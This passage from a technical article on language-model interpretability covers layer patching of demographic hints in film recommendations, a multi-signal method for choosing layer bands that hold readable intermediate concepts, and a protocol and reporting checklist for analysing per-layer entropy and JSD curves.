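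The researchers averaged the scores over conversations and kept the ten highest-scoring layers for each model and type of hint, about a quarter to a third of the layers in a model this size. The paper describes these layers by their effects but doesn't list their numbers. In these layers, the size of the difference between the two hidden states correlated with how far the recommendations shifted, at up to 0.87. The correlations were much weaker for hints that a user was white, which produced no significant shift in any of the five models.

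A further experiment supports a causal role. When Qwen3-8B was given hints about race and age, removing the direction associated with race from a few top layers cut the share of films linked to a racial group by 6 percentage points, while a random change of the same size raised it by about 1 point.

The ranking is less informative about location. After the attention part of the last layer, the patched state fully determines the prediction, so that layer scores 1 by construction. The layers just before it will tend to score high too, so the ten selected layers may just be late ones. Plotting the score for every layer would show where it rises, and so at which layer the information reaches the last token. Patching only the update from each layer, instead of the whole state, would show which layers contribute that information.

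### Setting boundaries from several signals

Some recent work avoids relying on one bend. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, needed to know which layers hold readable intermediate concepts, such as "black hole" in a question whose answer is "event horizon". They set the boundaries from five signals, all computed with the J-lens:

- how similarly two layers arrange the directions for vocabulary tokens, measured by *centred kernel alignment*, a score from 0 to 1 that does not depend on rotation
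- how often the top token is the actual next token
- the excess kurtosis of the logits
- whether the top token stays likely across positions, compared with shuffled positions
- the effective number of dimensions of the token directions

The band of layers had to start after the unstable early layers and end before the model shifted to predicting the next token. Gong and colleagues chose the band before looking at any results on their concept task, so they could not pick the layers that made the method look best.

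| Model | Number of layers | Chosen band | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–29 | 81% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 6–44 | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6–37 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 8–59 | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 34–75 | 53% |

Using several signals prevented at least one mistake. Kurtosis in Llama-3.1-8B spiked in the first few layers, which alone could have been mistaken for the start of the band, but the top tokens did not yet persist there. Choosing the band still required judgement because the procedure has no numerical rule for combining the signals. All the signals depend on the J-lens, so a failure of the lens in early layers could shift them together. The band also covers four fifths of the network, so it excludes few layers.

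The interventions supported the concepts better than they supported the boundaries of the band. Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's direction with another's and counted a trial as a success if the new concept's answer entered the top ten predictions and the old concept's answer dropped out. This worked in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with at most 2% for random directions. Testing the boundaries would require making the same replacement inside and outside the band.

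Two studies can find a boundary at a similar depth and disagree about what the layers after it do. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Gong and colleagues place the start of the concept band, where layers have usable intermediate concepts, at layer 34 of 80. Another study reports a transition near that depth in Llama 3.1 70B, but interprets it as the point after which layers mainly refine the next token. Replacing concepts at each layer and measuring the effect on both the next token and later ones would help decide between these interpretations.

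### A protocol

1. Write down the prediction before plotting anything: which quantity should change, in which direction, at roughly what depth, and what result would count against the explanation.
2. Choose the texts, token positions and lens. Check that the lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer.
3. Compute entropy and JSD for each token from the full distributions, and keep the values for individual tokens as well as the averages.
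4. Locate the bend on half of the texts and check it on the other half. Resample whole texts to find the uncertainty in both its size and its layer.
5. Repeat the curve with a second lens, without tokens that have massive activations, on shuffled text and in an untrained model. Plot the lengths of the hidden states beside it.
6. Skip each layer in turn and record the JSD between the normal and altered outputs. Compare the layer at the bend with its neighbours, and inputs that show a large bend with inputs that show a small one.
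7. If the claim concerns particular information, patch states between matched prompts at every layer and look for where the effect rises. Include patches from unrelated prompts and random changes of the same size.
8. Repeat the main result in a second model at the same relative depth.
9. Describe the bend as a change in computation only if step 6 or 7 supports it. If only the first five steps succeed, call it a change in the measured distribution.

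### What to report

- Hidden-state position: the layer numbering, whether the state comes before or after the feed-forward part, and which stream it comes from if the model has several.
- Normalisation: whether the code applies the final normalisation to intermediate states, and any centring or rescaling.
- Lens: its type, its training data if it has any, and the result of the last-layer test. For methods without a lens, give the bins, temperature or kernel width instead.
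- Units: bits or nats, and whether a JSD value is the divergence or its square root.
- Token selection: which positions enter the average, how long the texts are, and which tokens the analysis leaves out.
- Threshold rule: the value, whether the curve must stay below it or only cross it once, and which data set the choice.
- Baseline: the values for shuffled labels, shuffled text, an untrained model or random interventions, whichever apply.
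- Uncertainty: the number of texts as well as tokens, the spread across texts, and an interval for the layer of any bend.
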